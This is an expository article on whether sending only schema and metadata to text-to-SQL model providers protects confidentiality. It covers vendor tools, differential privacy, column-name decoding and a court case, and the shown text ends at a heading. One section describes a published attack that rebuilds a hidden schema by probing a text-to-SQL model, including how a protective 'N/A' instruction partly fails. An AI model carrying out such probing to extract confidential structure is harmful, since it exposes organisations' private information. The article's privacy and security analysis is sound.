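# Does sending only schema and metadata to a model provider keep data confidential?

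## How metadata-only systems work and what they promise

Text-to-SQL means turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard database language. Computer scientists have worked on it since the 1970s, and large language models have made it a common feature of database software. Organisations typically reach the strongest models over the internet. The software sends a prompt to the model provider, the company that runs the model, and receives text in return, so everything in the prompt leaves the organisation.

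A hospital cannot casually send its patient records to an outside company, so many tools use a metadata-only design. The tool sends the model provider the user's question and a description of the database, but not the rows. The core of that description is the schema, which lists the tables, their columns and data types, and the links between tables. Metadata covers all information about a database other than its rows, including the schema, comments, value ranges and statistics. Vendors often present this design as a way to keep data private, but whether it does depends a good deal on which information must stay secret and from whom.

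### From question to answer

A small example from Abedini, Mohapatra and colleagues (2025), in *MaskSQL*, shows the whole route. A database on hospital patients in New York has three tables:

| Table | Columns |
|---|---|
| Patients | pid (a patient number), name, hiv_status, diagnosis, treatment |
| Hospital | hid (a hospital number), name, address |
| Admissions | aid (an admission number), pid, hid, date |

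A doctor with little experience of databases wants to know how many patients the New York Hospital admitted with a positive HIV status.

The tool first reads the schema. Database systems keep a catalogue of their tables and columns, which software can query much like any other table, so this step need not touch any patient records. The tool writes the catalogue out as text, listing the twelve columns, their types (hiv_status is an integer), and the two links that tie each admission to a patient and a hospital. For a large database, it may select only the tables that seem relevant to the question. It then adds the doctor's question and some instructions to the schema text and sends the result to the provider.

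Abedini and colleagues write this compactly. A schema is a triple $\mathcal{S} = (\mathcal{T}, \mathcal{C}, \Phi)$ of tables, columns and the constraints that link them. With a question $\mathcal{Q}$, a prompt $P$ and a language model $f$, the SQL query is

$$\mathcal{Y} = f(P(\mathcal{Q}, \mathcal{S})).$$

Every column also has a set of stored values, $V$, which does not appear in the formula. The argument that metadata-only designs protect privacy depends on $V$ being absent from it.

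For the doctor's question the model might return:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT Patients.pid)
FROM Admissions
JOIN Patients ON Admissions.pid = Patients.pid
JOIN Hospital ON Admissions.hid = Hospital.hid
WHERE Hospital.name = 'New York Hospital'
  AND Patients.hiv_status = 1;
```

The query runs on the hospital's own system, and the count appears on the doctor's screen. In a strict metadata-only design, the provider never learns the count, but some tools also return results to the model. In the database program DataGrip, for example, an agent can run queries and receives a small sample of the results, according to JetBrains' *AI Assistant 2026.3 Help*.

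The doctor wrote "positive", but the `hiv_status` column stores a 1, and nothing in the column's name or type connects the two. A model that has only the schema may well write `hiv_status = 'positive'` and get the wrong answer. The obvious remedy is to tell the model which values the column holds, but then the description of the database includes some of its contents.

A cautious hospital cannot withhold the schema as well, because the model needs the column names, or some stand-in for them, to write queries that run. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) tested this in *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, 500 questions about a standard supply-chain test database and ran the resulting queries on a live Oracle system. Without any schema, about 2 per cent of the answers were correct, and nearly all the failures came from queries that would not run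 because they used column names that did not exist. A short hand-written description of the schema raised accuracy to 62 per cent. A stronger model would be better at guessing conventional names, but it would still have no way to work out what a particular hospital had called its columns.

When the doctor has the answer, the provider has the prompt and the SQL, which its own model wrote. Abedini and colleagues point out that the prompt discloses a table called Patients, a column called hiv_status, and "positive" as a likely value. The prompt also contains the name of the hospital, which is a literal, meaning a specific value that the doctor typed.

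### What DBeaver and AskDB send

DBeaver is a program for browsing databases and writing queries, with a built-in AI assistant. DBeaver's *Data privacy* promises that by default only table and column names go to the AI provider. Users must agree to send metadata the first time they use AI completion on a connection. They can also limit which tables are included and turn on logging of the full request. The provider's own privacy policy governs how it handles the request, unless the customer uses Ollama, which runs models on the user's machine or a company server.

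"Only table and column names" is slightly inaccurate. In DBeaver's *AI Assistant settings*, the option to send column data types is on by default, while the options for descriptions, primary keys and foreign keys (the links between tables) are off. DBeaver also has to send the user's question for the model to translate. Another tool reads sample rows and passes them to the model, ten unless the request specifies otherwise and 200 at most. DBeaver's *Data read actions* explains that this tool works only when enabled. An earlier edition of *AI Assistant settings* warned that sample rows may contain sensitive data, yet listed the tool under "Advanced metadata read". Sample rows are data, so a customer who approves "metadata" should check what the vendor includes in that term.

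AskDB is an open-source toolkit that programmers build into their own applications. Its developer, Yahya Gilany, writes in AskDB's *Privacy model* that the request to the model contains the question, the schema text and the name of the SQL dialect. Gilany says it never contains rows, passwords, query results or the user's identity, except for anything someone types into the question. AskDB also stops earlier in the process than DBeaver does. It checks that the model's reply is a single read-only statement, then passes it to the application, which decides whether to run it.

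The schema text can contain more than names. AskDB's *The schema artifact* describes how a team can write descriptions, alternative names and typical phrases for each table, and can list a column's allowed values, such as pending, paid, shipped or cancelled for an order status. AskDB adds the team's notes to the prompt as comments. A team can also mark a column as sensitive, but by default the column's name stays in the prompt with a tag attached. In the hospital's case, the provider would receive `hiv_status` along with a label showing that the hospital considers it sensitive. A stricter setting removes the column from the prompt, but then the model cannot write the doctor's query.

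Both vendors make a narrow promise that no rows go to the provider. It appears as "No table data" on the *Data privacy* page of the documentation for CloudBeaver, DBeaver's browser-based version. This is a good promise because it concerns the contents of a message, which a customer can check by reading the log or the source code. There is no particular reason to doubt it for the default settings.

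Marketing easily turns the narrow promise that records are not sent to the model into the broad promise that nothing sensitive gets out. AskDB's front page has the slogans "No data leaves your stack" and "Your data never touches the model" near a list of what does leave. Researchers make the same step. In *FACTS*, Yuan, Shabani and Liu (2025) call their table-summarising system privacy-compliant because it sends models only schemas, although it also passes error traces and execution outputs to a panel of models when a query fails. They argue that the American health-privacy law HIPAA and the European data protection regulation GDPR prohibit exposing individual records to outside model services, but that exposing the question or the schema is acceptable in many cases. That may be right, but readers have to work out which cases, and compliance with a rule about individual records would not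 settle whether a hospital has given away something it wanted to keep.

General advice on text-to-SQL privacy does not help much with protecting the prompt either. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, lists three privacy safeguards: masking personal identifiers in query outputs, adding noise to aggregate outputs, and restricting the agent's database permissions. All three either limit access to the database or alter its outputs.

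### Whose secret, and from whom

Statistical offices have had to think about disclosure for longer than software vendors, because they publish figures about people whose answers they must protect. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) defines a disclosure as an event in which a person or organisation learns, through released data, something new about another person or organisation. The definition depends on what somebody learns and does not mention rows of data.

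The hospital has at least three kinds of information to protect. The first is facts about a person, such as that a certain patient is HIV-positive, or was a patient at all. The second is facts about the organisation, such as that it keeps HIV status in the same table as names and treatments, or that someone there is currently counting HIV admissions. For a company, the equivalent might be a table named after an unannounced product. The third is facts useful to an intruder. Someone who breaks into the hospital's network and already knows that `hiv_status` is in Patients, and that Patients joins to Admissions through `pid`, can write a working query at the first attempt. In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, schema names took a model from almost no correct queries to a clear majority, which gives some idea of how much they would help an intruder.

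A single piece of metadata can reveal one kind of information and not another. The column name `hiv_status` reveals nothing about any patient and only a little about the hospital, but it is quite useful to an attacker looking for sensitive data.

The model provider is best placed to learn these things because it receives every prompt in full and every query its model writes. A criminal who breaches the provider, or a court that orders it to produce records, gets whatever the provider still stores, so its retention rules matter in both cases. Someone eavesdropping on the network normally sees only encrypted traffic and has to draw inferences from its timing, volume and destination. Another user of the same tool doesn't receive the hospital's prompts but can question the system and study the replies. Abedini and colleagues cite an attack of this sort, in which an adversary reconstructs a proprietary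 schema by probing a text-to-SQL system with carefully chosen queries. Moving the model onto the hospital's own servers would shut out the provider but wouldn't stop another user from probing the system.

### Kinds of disclosure

The statistical literature has more exact terms for the disclosure of facts about a person. Identity disclosure occurs when an observer connects a known person with a particular record, such as by working out which patient number belongs to a neighbour. Attribute disclosure occurs when the observer learns a value about the person, such as the neighbour's HIV status. This can happen without finding the person's record. If every patient from one small village is HIV-positive, anyone who knows that the neighbour is a patient from that village can infer the neighbour's status. Membership disclosure occurs when the observer learns that the person is in the dataset. This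 can be harmless, but sometimes membership is itself the sensitive fact. LMU-OSC's *Privacy Concepts*, a tutorial on anonymising research data, gives the example of a study of undocumented immigrants. The same would be true of a database that held only the patients of an HIV clinic.

All three depend on background knowledge, meaning what the observer already knows and can combine with what it receives. In the best-known case, which LMU-OSC recount, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts in a hospital dataset without names by matching it against the public voter roll. Prompts can also be combined with background knowledge. If a prompt asks about HIV-positive admissions on a particular date, someone who remembers which politician went into hospital that day could link the question to that politician.

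Promises about disclosure are hard to keep because nobody can list in advance all the background knowledge an attacker might have. *A Roadmap for Disclosure Avoidance* (2024), a National Academies report on a US household survey, observes that a dataset can pass tests against specific attacks and specific outside sources and still be exposed to an attacker, such as a subject's co-worker or former spouse, who has a different source.

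### Would the message change if one person's row changed?

Differential privacy avoids having to draw up that list. The idea dates from 2006, and Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, describe the basic technique, in which a trusted server computes the true answer to a query and adds random noise before releasing it. The definition does not ask what an observer could work out from a message. It compares the message with the one that would have gone out if a single person's data had been different. A procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if

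$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D') \in O]$$

for every pair of neighbouring databases $D$ and $D'$ and every set of outputs $O$.

Here $M$ is the process that turns a database into a message, including any random choices it makes. $D$ is one possible state of the database, and $D'$ is the same database with one person's data changed or removed. $O$ is any set of possible messages, such as all those that contain the word "positive". $\Pr$ is the probability over the random choices in $M$, and $e$ is the constant 2.718 (rounded). The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), which is zero or larger, is the privacy loss. Suppose a message would have a 10 per cent chance of appearing without a patient's record. Including the record can raise that chance to at most about 11 per cent if $\varepsilon = 0.1$, or about 27 per cent if $\varepsilon = 1$. The same factor, $e^\varepsilon$,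 also limits how far the chance can fall, because $D$ and $D'$ can be swapped.

A common variant adds a small constant $\delta$ to the right-hand side, which allows the bound to fail slightly. A large enough $\varepsilon$ makes the guarantee nearly meaningless, so the claim that a product "uses differential privacy" tells readers little unless it comes with the value of $\varepsilon$. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is the official US guidance for judging such claims.

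In a database, "one person's data" has to mean every row about that person. A patient with four admissions has one row in Patients and four in Admissions, and all five must change together. It also matters whether one changes the data or removes it, because removing a patient lowers the number of patients by one, while changing a diagnosis leaves it the same. The National Academies panel notes that the version based on changing data suits cases where the number of records is already public.

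The guarantee holds whatever the observer already knows. It does not stop people from learning about the population, and its inventors did not intend it to. In the panel's example, a study linking smoking to lung cancer lets everyone infer something about the smokers they know, including those who took no part in the study.

Now let $M$ be the step that builds the hospital's prompt, and hold the doctor's question fixed. The tool copies the same twelve column names whatever the rows contain, so the prompt has probability 1 under both $D$ and $D'$, and the inequality holds with $\varepsilon = 0$. A message fixed without looking at the rows therefore has zero privacy loss for those rows, however many times it is sent.

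If the tool instead attaches one real row from Patients, the message containing that row has probability 1 under $D$ and probability 0 if the row is changed. The inequality would then require $1 \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot 0$, which no value of $\varepsilon$ satisfies. An exact "latest admission date" also violates the inequality if a single patient's admission sets it. Data-dependent metadata is metadata that the tool computes from the rows and that can change with one person's record.

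So a tool that adds no random noise can only score zero or unlimited. Anyone can apply the definition to any part of a prompt by asking whether that part would change if one person's row changed or went missing.

A yes means that the general guarantee no longer applies and someone has to examine the particular figure, which involves uncertain guesses about background knowledge. It does not prove harm. For example, almost nobody would learn anything from a patient total that changes from 150,000 to 149,999.

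The prompt is independent of the rows only if nobody who wrote part of it had looked at them. The hospital calculation held the question fixed, but doctors write questions using what they know about their patients. A doctor who has just read a chart and types the patient's name and diagnosis into the question box has put the contents of a row into the prompt. An analyst who browses the table before writing a column description can do the same, less obviously.

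The zero also covers only the rows. `hiv_status` is a column in both $D$ and $D'$, so comparing them cannot measure what the column name reveals. Even if the hospital deleted every patient record, the provider would still learn from the same prompt that the hospital keeps HIV status beside names and treatments, and that someone there wanted a count.

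## What table names, column names and data types reveal

Some of what a schema reveals takes no skill to read. The column name `hiv_status` reveals little to the model provider, because hospitals commonly record HIV status. But suppose the hospital's personnel database has a table called `planned_redundancies`, with columns for employee number, site, notice date and union membership. Even if the table is empty, anyone who reads those names learns almost as much as they would from a full one: the hospital is planning redundancies, which it may not yet have told its staff, and somebody thought union membership worth recording beside the notice date.

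How much a name reveals depends on what outsiders would already assume. A column called `hiv_status` would reveal far more in an airline's or a bank's database than in a hospital's. Names can also reveal plans, because people create a table before they fill it.

Data types add less, and mostly just clarify ambiguous names. For example, a column called `last_seen` could hold a time or a place, and its type shows which. Links between tables can reveal more. A link from `planned_redundancies` to a table of sick leave would suggest that managers are choosing whom to dismiss based on their absences, although the link might exist only to calculate final pay.

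A few table and column names contain data themselves. Staff name tables after clients, lawsuits and takeover targets, and a spreadsheet loaded into a database may have one column per customer. Unlike the hospital's twelve column names, these names can change with one person's data, because removing a customer could remove a column name from the prompt.

### Names that exposed a practice

The Markup's *From “Heavy Purchasers” of Pregnancy Tests to the Depression-Prone* (2023) describes a leaked file that Wolfie Christl, a privacy researcher at Cracked Labs, found on the website of Xandr, Microsoft's advertising platform. The file listed 650,000 audience segments, which are groups of people whom advertisers can pay to reach. Each row held a segment's name, its supplier and two identification numbers. The file did not list any individual consumers.

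The names alone showed that companies were selling access to heavy buyers of pregnancy tests, people prone to depression, people who visit mosques, and people who feel that they "get a raw deal out of life". Some names also showed how the trade worked. The name of one list of adults to target for an ADHD drug included the instruction "NO COLORADO", and The Markup explains that some segments came with orders not to use them in states with privacy laws. Other segments seemed to be made for a single campaign, such as one for the phone company Cricket Wireless that combined visitors to competitors' shops with visitors to military bases. Microsoft removed the file after The Markup asked about it. By then Christl had shared it with journalists in two countries, and Cracked Labs' *The Xandr File* credits their reports with prompting further investigations in several more.

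These were entries in a sales catalogue, not column names, but a broker's table of consumers needs the same kind of labels, and a prompt describing that table would contain them. No one could tell from the names whether the labels were accurate. Paul Bowers, a reader of The Markup, learned that his supermarket's records placed him in "Tough Times", a segment for older people on low incomes, and said the company's figures for his income were "way off".

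A field name can also mislead people about what the data's owner is doing. In March 2019 the Dutch researcher Victor Gevers found an unprotected database with the details of 1.8 million women in China. One field was labelled "BreedReady" in English. *Chinese database detailing ‘breedready’ status of millions of women discovered by researcher* (Owoseje, 2019) reports that Gevers suggested a connection with China's falling birth rate, while others thought the database probably belonged to a dating site. *Exposed Chinese database of 1.8M women includes a ‘BreedReady’ status* (SiliconANGLE, 2019) adds that Gevers saw no way to be certain what the field meant.

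This database also leaked its rows, including phone numbers and addresses, which surely put the women in greater danger, but both headlines were about the column name. The rows gave some evidence of what the name meant: the youngest woman listed was 15, the youngest marked "BreedReady" was 18, and nearly nine in ten were single. Someone with only the schema would have seen the alarming word without that evidence. A column name that outsiders misread can therefore harm an organisation, and it is hard to correct them without disclosing more.

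### Whether cryptic names protect

Many real databases have column names that are harder to read than the hospital's, such as `eSal` or `GICS_IND_GRP_CD`. An organisation might hope that outsiders can't interpret them.

*NameGuess* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested how well language models decode abbreviated column names. It used 9,218 columns from the open data of San Francisco, Chicago and Los Angeles, and asked models to recover each full name from an abbreviated version. GPT-4 got 69.3 per cent exactly right and people got 43.4 per cent. This doesn't fully settle how much a model could decode from metadata alone, because the abbreviations were created for the experiment rather than taken from working databases, and some versions of the test also gave the model sample values from the table, which consistently helped.

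Cai, Sheen and Doan (2025), in *Columbo*, removed that help. Their system sees only table names and column names, on the grounds that privacy rules often put the rows out of reach. It runs on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and works in stages:

1. It sends the model up to 30 table schemas at a time and asks it to group related tables and to summarise each table and each group in a phrase.
2. It then sends column names in batches of ten, along with the name of their table and the names and summaries of related tables. The model splits each column name into pieces, expands each piece, and joins the results. In this way `eSal` becomes "e" and "Sal", then "Employee Salary".
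3. Finally it looks for pieces that the model has expanded inconsistently, such as "dt" as both "date" and "data". It asks the model whether the piece should always mean the same thing in this database, and corrects the names accordingly.

Much of what a model can infer about a column comes from the surrounding names. By itself, `RUSS_CD` looks like "Russian Code". If the model also receives the table name, `RUSSELL_INDEX`, it can infer that the column holds a Russell code.

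Cai and colleagues tested the system on the NameGuess data and on four datasets whose abbreviations came from the people who built the databases. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the true name or a listed synonym, such as "picture credit" for "photo credit". The table gives the percentage of columns that each method expanded correctly. The middle column of results comes from a reduced version of Columbo that saw column names but no table names or summaries.

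| Dataset | Origin | Columns | NameGuess | Columbo, column names only | Columbo, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NG | open data from three US cities | 9,196 | 81.5 | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Finance | a company | 443 | 73.8 | 84.4 | 87.6 |
| University | a company | 1,563 | 63.2 | 69.3 | 92.2 |
| AW | variant of a Microsoft sample database | 825 | 72.6 | 73.1 | 93.3 |
| EDI | environmental research | 3,830 | 65.3 | 87.1 | 90.7 |

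On the four datasets with real abbreviations, Columbo was correct for 87.6 to 93.3 per cent of columns, compared with 63.2 to 73.8 per cent for the NameGuess method. The Finance and University datasets provide the best evidence because their owners have not allowed Cai and colleagues to publish them, so they are unlikely to be in the model's training data. The AW score is less reliable because its sample database has been public for years.

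A whole schema is easier to interpret than a list of columns. In the University row, accuracy rose from 69 to 92 per cent when the model could see how the tables fitted together. A tool that puts the full schema in its prompt gives the provider the same advantage. Newer models should do better, so these figures are closer to a minimum than a maximum.

The model had more trouble decoding private shorthand. The environmental data included a table called `2006_JD_SnowShrub`, in which "JD" refers to the person who uploaded it, something general knowledge of abbreviations would not reveal. When Cai and colleagues asked the model to expand table names, it scored 91 and 98 per cent on the two company datasets but only 62 per cent on the environmental data.

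An organisation could give its tables and columns arbitrary names, but its text-to-SQL tool would become less accurate because the provider's model needs to understand the schema. Zhang and colleagues found that abbreviating the column names in a standard benchmark cut an older text-to-SQL model's accuracy from 66.6 to 56.1 per cent. The usual remedy is to add plain-language descriptions of the columns to the prompt, but these reveal what the abbreviations hid. Users' questions also help the provider to decode names. If a doctor asks about patients with HIV and the model correctly writes `hs_cd = 1`, the provider can tell from the query what `hs_cd` means. Keeping the meaning from the provider would require software that replaces real names with symbols and disguises the question before sending the prompt.

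### Schemas that a model has seen before

Some schemas identify a specific dataset. Anyone who has taken a statistics course would probably recognise a table with the columns `sepal_length`, `sepal_width`, `petal_length`, `petal_width` and `species` as the Iris dataset, a set of flower measurements used in teaching for decades. A language model trained on internet text can also recognise it, and may have memorised its rows.

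Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, checked this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. They relied on the fact that a public table usually circulates as a plain text file, which a model can memorise like any other text. Four tests looked for signs of it:

| Test | What the researchers gave the model | What the model had to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Header | the first rows of the file | the next rows, word for word |
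| Row completion | consecutive rows from a random place | the next row, word for word |
| Feature completion | a random row with one highly distinctive value missing | the missing value |
| First token | consecutive rows from a random place | the first fragment of the next row |

Six of the datasets had been freely available before 2021: Iris, Wine, Adult, Housing, Diabetes and the Titanic passenger list. Both models could continue the opening rows of all six. There was also evidence that they could reproduce rows from the middle of Iris, Wine, Diabetes and Titanic, so Bordt and colleagues concluded that the models had essentially memorised those four datasets in full. Five other datasets had not been freely available before 2022, and the tests found no memorised rows from them. Open models such as Llama 3 had mostly memorised only the opening rows, except for Iris.

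A positive result is strong evidence of memorisation, because a model can't guess a long run of measurements by luck. A negative result is weaker evidence, because the model may have memorised rows that these prompts failed to draw out. Memorisation is also harder to distinguish from good guessing when a column has only a few common values. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) therefore includes a baseline that scores each possible answer by how often its values occur in the real table.

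Every one of these tests supplied rows or values along with the names, so they do not show that a schema alone will make a model reproduce a table. A model that recognises a schema has not necessarily memorised the rows. One of the five newer datasets, a set of credit records from the company FICO, is available only after registration. Both models could supply its column names and possible values but showed no sign of having memorised its contents.

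A model can recite only rows that its provider already had. If a company loads a public dataset into its database, the provider may learn from the schema which dataset the company uses, but nothing more. The risk is greater when an organisation has combined a public dataset with its own confidential records. The provider could identify the public part from the column names and would then have background knowledge about the people in the confidential part.

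### Guessing the contents of an unfamiliar table

A model can guess some of the patterns in a hospital's records without having seen them, such as that older patients have more admissions and premature babies weigh less than others. In *Do You Really Need Public Data?*, Hod, Rosenblatt and Stoyanovich (2025) tried to use such knowledge by giving three models from 2024 a short description of a dataset's topic and a schema with each column's name, type, brief description, and allowed values or range. Each model then invented data in two ways. It wrote out rows directly, and it also decided which columns influence which and with what probabilities, then wrote a program that generated rows from those decisions.

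The real datasets came from a US census survey, a disability survey and a workplace survey. Hod and colleagues chose editions of the disability and workplace surveys released in April 2024, after the training cutoffs of some of the models, to reduce the chance that a model was reproducing memorized data. Classifiers trained first on the invented rows, and then on the real data under differential privacy, could perform substantially better than classifiers that skipped the first step, especially when the real dataset was small. The invented rows were less useful for other tasks, such as choosing the settings of a privacy method.

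Other researchers have found models less knowledgeable about populations. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, compared models' answers with ten large datasets on Americans' health, income, education, crime and opinions. In one method, they asked a model the same question many times, such as whether a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana, and compared the mix of answers with the true proportion. The models did poorly overall. *A Note on Statistically Accurate Tabular Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) offers a reason: models choose words by how often they occur in text, and a category that people write about a lot may be rare in life.

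These findings can both be right. A model may correctly predict that two columns rise and fall together, which is useful for training a classifier, and still badly misjudge how common each value is. Neither experiment tests column names alone, because Hod and colleagues also supplied the allowed values, and Plečko and colleagues asked their questions in full sentences. A provider that received only the names would have less information.

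Even a model's most accurate guesses from a schema are about people in general. The model would make the same guesses if the hospital replaced all its patients with different ones, because the prompt would be the same. Hod and colleagues rely on this when they count their invented rows as causing no privacy loss. If a schema has zero privacy loss, analysing it cannot add any, provided the model has not learned the rows from somewhere else. The danger to individual patients must come from other parts of the prompt.

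### Does a schema help an intruder?

Two security experts argued under oath in Chicago about what a database's table names, column names and data types reveal. In August 2018 Matt Chapman, a data journalist who had investigated the city's parking tickets, used the Illinois Freedom of Information Act to ask its Department of Finance for a list of the tables, columns and data types in CANVAS, the database that stores the tickets. He included a short SQL query that would pull the list from the database's catalogue, and he did not ask for any rows.

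The city refused. The Act exempts technical information about data processing and lists examples, including "file layouts" and "source listings". The list ends with "any other information that, if disclosed, would jeopardize the security of the system". Chapman sued, and the case went to trial in January 2020. The Appellate Court of Illinois' *Chapman v. Chicago Department of Finance* (2022) gives the fullest account of the testimony.

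Bruce Coffing, the city's chief information security officer, argued that keeping names secret helps defenders notice an attack. An intruder who does not know whether a column is called `L_name` or `last_name` has to guess, and wrong guesses cause errors that show up in the logs defenders watch. If the intruder already has the names, they can write a precise attack that looks like normal activity. Coffing had SQL injection particularly in mind. In this kind of attack, someone types a fragment of SQL into a form field meant for something like a surname, and a badly written application passes it to the database, which runs it. He warned that an attacker could use this to copy drivers' personal details, mark a ticket as paid, or cut a fine from $500 to $1.

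Thomas Ptacek, who has spent 25 years finding security flaws in software, testified for Chapman that breaking in requires a vulnerability and that publishing a schema does not create one. A well-built ticket search would accept only numbers in the ticket field, so knowing every column name in the database would not help an attacker. An attacker who does find a way in can simply retrieve the schema, which makes it "the product of an attack and not a predicate". In his view, source code would help an intruder avoid detection, but a schema would not. He also noted that the federal government publishes database schemas on data.gov. He conceded that someone hunting for Social Security numbers could use schemas to decide which systems were worth attacking.

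In *I Went To SQL Injection Court*, written after the trial, Ptacek adds that automated programs attack every computer on the internet all day, so a few more wrong guesses would not stand out. He also says attackers don't need a schema to choose targets, since everyone already knows that a parking-ticket system holds personal information. He regrets having stated in writing that a schema would be of only "marginal value" to an attacker, because the city's lawyers treated this as an admission that it had some value.

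Three courts then ruled on the case:

- The trial judge decided that the words about jeopardising security applied to every item on the list, so the city had to prove that releasing the schema would be dangerous. The judge found that Coffing had not explained persuasively how a field name would let an attacker escape detection, preferred Ptacek's account, and ordered the city to release the list.
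- In February 2022 the appellate court agreed. It held that the city had to show by clear and convincing evidence that disclosure *would* endanger the system, and that showing it *could* was not enough. It did not weigh the experts afresh, and asked only whether the trial judge's finding was a reasonable one.
- In May 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court's *Chapman v. Chicago Department of Finance* (2023) reversed both decisions. The justices read the words about security as applying only to "any other information". File layouts were therefore exempt automatically, with no need to prove any danger. They then looked up "file layout" and "schema" in dictionaries and found "a difference in name only".

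Treating a schema as a file layout is poor computer science. Ptacek objects that different database programs can store the same schema in quite different file layouts, and that a schema exists so that people don't have to think about how the files are arranged. But that classification was enough to decide the case, so the justices expressly declined to consider the city's other argument, that it had proved the danger. The only finding of fact on the danger is therefore the trial judge's, that the city failed to meet a demanding standard of proof for one system. That is much narrower than a ruling that schemas are harmless.

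Chapman never received the list through the courts, and attempts to change the law have stalled. State senator Donald DeWitte's bill, Illinois General Assembly's *SB3076* (2024), would have required public bodies to describe every field of their databases in plain text and give enough detail about the structure for people to request specific queries. The association of Illinois counties registered its opposition in ISACo's *FOIA-LIST OF PUBLIC DOCUMENTS* (2024), and the bill died in January 2025, according to BillTrack50. DeWitte reintroduced it that month as Illinois General Assembly's *SB0226* (2025), and the last recorded action was on 11 April 2025, when the Senate sent it back to its Assignments committee. The Better Government Association counted 80 bills affecting the Act introduced by late summer 2025, of which only four, not including SB0226, became law.

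Ptacek had the better argument about whether a schema helps someone break in. An intruder who can run queries can usually look up the table and column names with a query much like the one in Chapman's letter, so a stolen schema saves a little time and some activity that might be detected. This also weakens the comparison with the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, whose model could not look up the names it lacked.

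Coffing's point is stronger when the intruder cannot read the catalogue. The stolen password may belong to an account with narrow permissions, or the flaw may return no visible output, so that the attacker has to work out each name letter by letter. A schema would be a real help in either case. It would also help an attacker choose targets, as Ptacek conceded. CANVAS was an unusual case because its purpose was public, while most companies' internal systems are obscure. Someone who stole a provider's stored prompts could search many customers' schemas at once for columns such as `ssn` or `card_number`.

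Keeping names secret is still not a good defence. A hospital that restricts what each account can read and fixes the flaws in its applications protects its database even if attackers know it has a column called `hiv_status`.

### What other users of the tool can find out

A schema can also escape through the question box. Many text-to-SQL tools show users the query that the model wrote, so that they can check it or learn from it. Klisura and Rios (2024), in *Unmasking Database Vulnerabilities*, asked how much of a hidden schema someone could rebuild from those queries alone, with no access to the database and no prior knowledge of it. Their attack has four steps:

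1. The attacker sends the tool about 50 inputs. Some are strings of random characters, and others are questions about the structure, such as a request to show the table names.
2. A second model, GPT-4, reads the replies and drafts a schema. If a reply contains `SELECT name FROM STUDENTS`, there must be a table called STUDENTS with a column called name. GPT-4 also suggests tables that would normally accompany it, such as COURSES.
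3. GPT-4 writes 30 more questions to fill the gaps. Asking which courses the students take may bring up a table of enrolments that nobody had mentioned.
4. GPT-4 assembles the final schema from all the replies.

Klisura and Rios scored the result with the F1 measure, which combines precision $P$, the share of the attacker's names that are real, with recall $R$, the share of the real names that the attacker found:

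$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction. A column counts only if the attacker also assigns it to the right table. The test databases came from two public benchmarks, Spider and BIRD, and these are some of the scores:

| Model under attack | Spider, tables | Spider, columns | BIRD, tables | BIRD, columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | .994 | .961 | .983 | .497 |
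| GPT-4 | .973 | .857 | .942 | .352 |
| GPT-4 with a protective instruction | .772 | .515 | .680 | .234 |
| SQLCoder | .777 | .714 | .741 | .337 |

Klisura and Rios report F1 scores of up to .99 for general models and .78 for models specially trained in SQL. Both figures are for table names only. The .99 is Code Llama's score, and they describe Code Llama elsewhere as one of the specially trained models, so the contrast between the two kinds is weaker than it sounds. Columns were much harder to recover on BIRD, though using 300 opening inputs instead of 50 raised the score for GPT-4's columns from .352 to .601. The databases were small, with five to seven tables on average, and a company with thousands of tables would take longer to map.

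The protective instruction was to answer "N/A" to gibberish and to any question about the schema. When the attack used only random strings, the instruction worked almost perfectly for GPT-4, whose score for Spider's table names fell from .652 to .014, but Llama 2 still leaked about half of the names. Under the full attack, GPT-4 still leaked most of the table names, because many of the later questions are ordinary ones that the tool is meant to answer, and a correct answer has to contain real names.

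The attack recovers names that the tool had already put in the model's prompt. It does not recover rows, because the model had not been given any and the attacker had no permission to run the queries. Klisura and Rios suggest that the stolen schema could then help with SQL injection, but Ptacek's objections apply to that suggestion. The more likely harm is that insiders will learn things they were not supposed to know. If the hospital's tool describes every database in every prompt, a nurse who can ask it questions could discover the name `planned_redundancies` in an afternoon.

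Klisura and Rios recommend building each prompt only from the parts of the schema that the user is allowed to see. Prompts for a nurse's questions, for example, would leave out the personnel tables, so the model could not reveal their structure to the nurse. Removing those tables from everyone's prompts, which DBeaver's table limits allow, would also keep their names from the provider, but the personnel department would then have to write its own SQL to query them.

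## Metadata that contains the data

Much of what text-to-SQL tools now send alongside column names depends on which patients are in the database. To help models interpret values such as the 1 that means "positive" in `hiv_status`, developers have kept adding information about column contents to the prompt, and they mostly still call it metadata.

*CodeS* (2024), a family of open text-to-SQL models, uses prompts that include, as database metadata, two distinct values from every column, which a short query fetches from the live table. For a gender column these would be "M" and "F", which is harmless, but for `Patients.name` they would be two patients' names. *ProSPy* (2026), a system for large company databases, gives the model value distributions, date ranges, the share of empty entries, sample values and a small preview of the data. *DexterSQL* (2026) builds a profile of each column that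 includes its minimum, its maximum and its most frequent values with their counts.

In *MCI-SQL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) are the most explicit about where such information comes from. They divide metadata into structure, semantics and statistics, and define statistics as "information derived from data instances". Their sample description of a column that counts views of forum posts gives 1,278 and 8,198 as typical values and 1 to 175,495 as the range. They write that such metadata can inform a model "without direct access to raw data instances", but 1,278 is a raw value that belongs to some post. To describe the format of text columns, their system also draws 200 random values and has a language model summarise the pattern. If the hospital did this with a hosted model, the provider would receive 200 patients' names, even if the summary described only their format.

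These researchers wanted accuracy on public test databases and did not promise confidentiality. The label "metadata only" becomes misleading when a vendor keeps it after adopting their methods.

### Which items come from the rows

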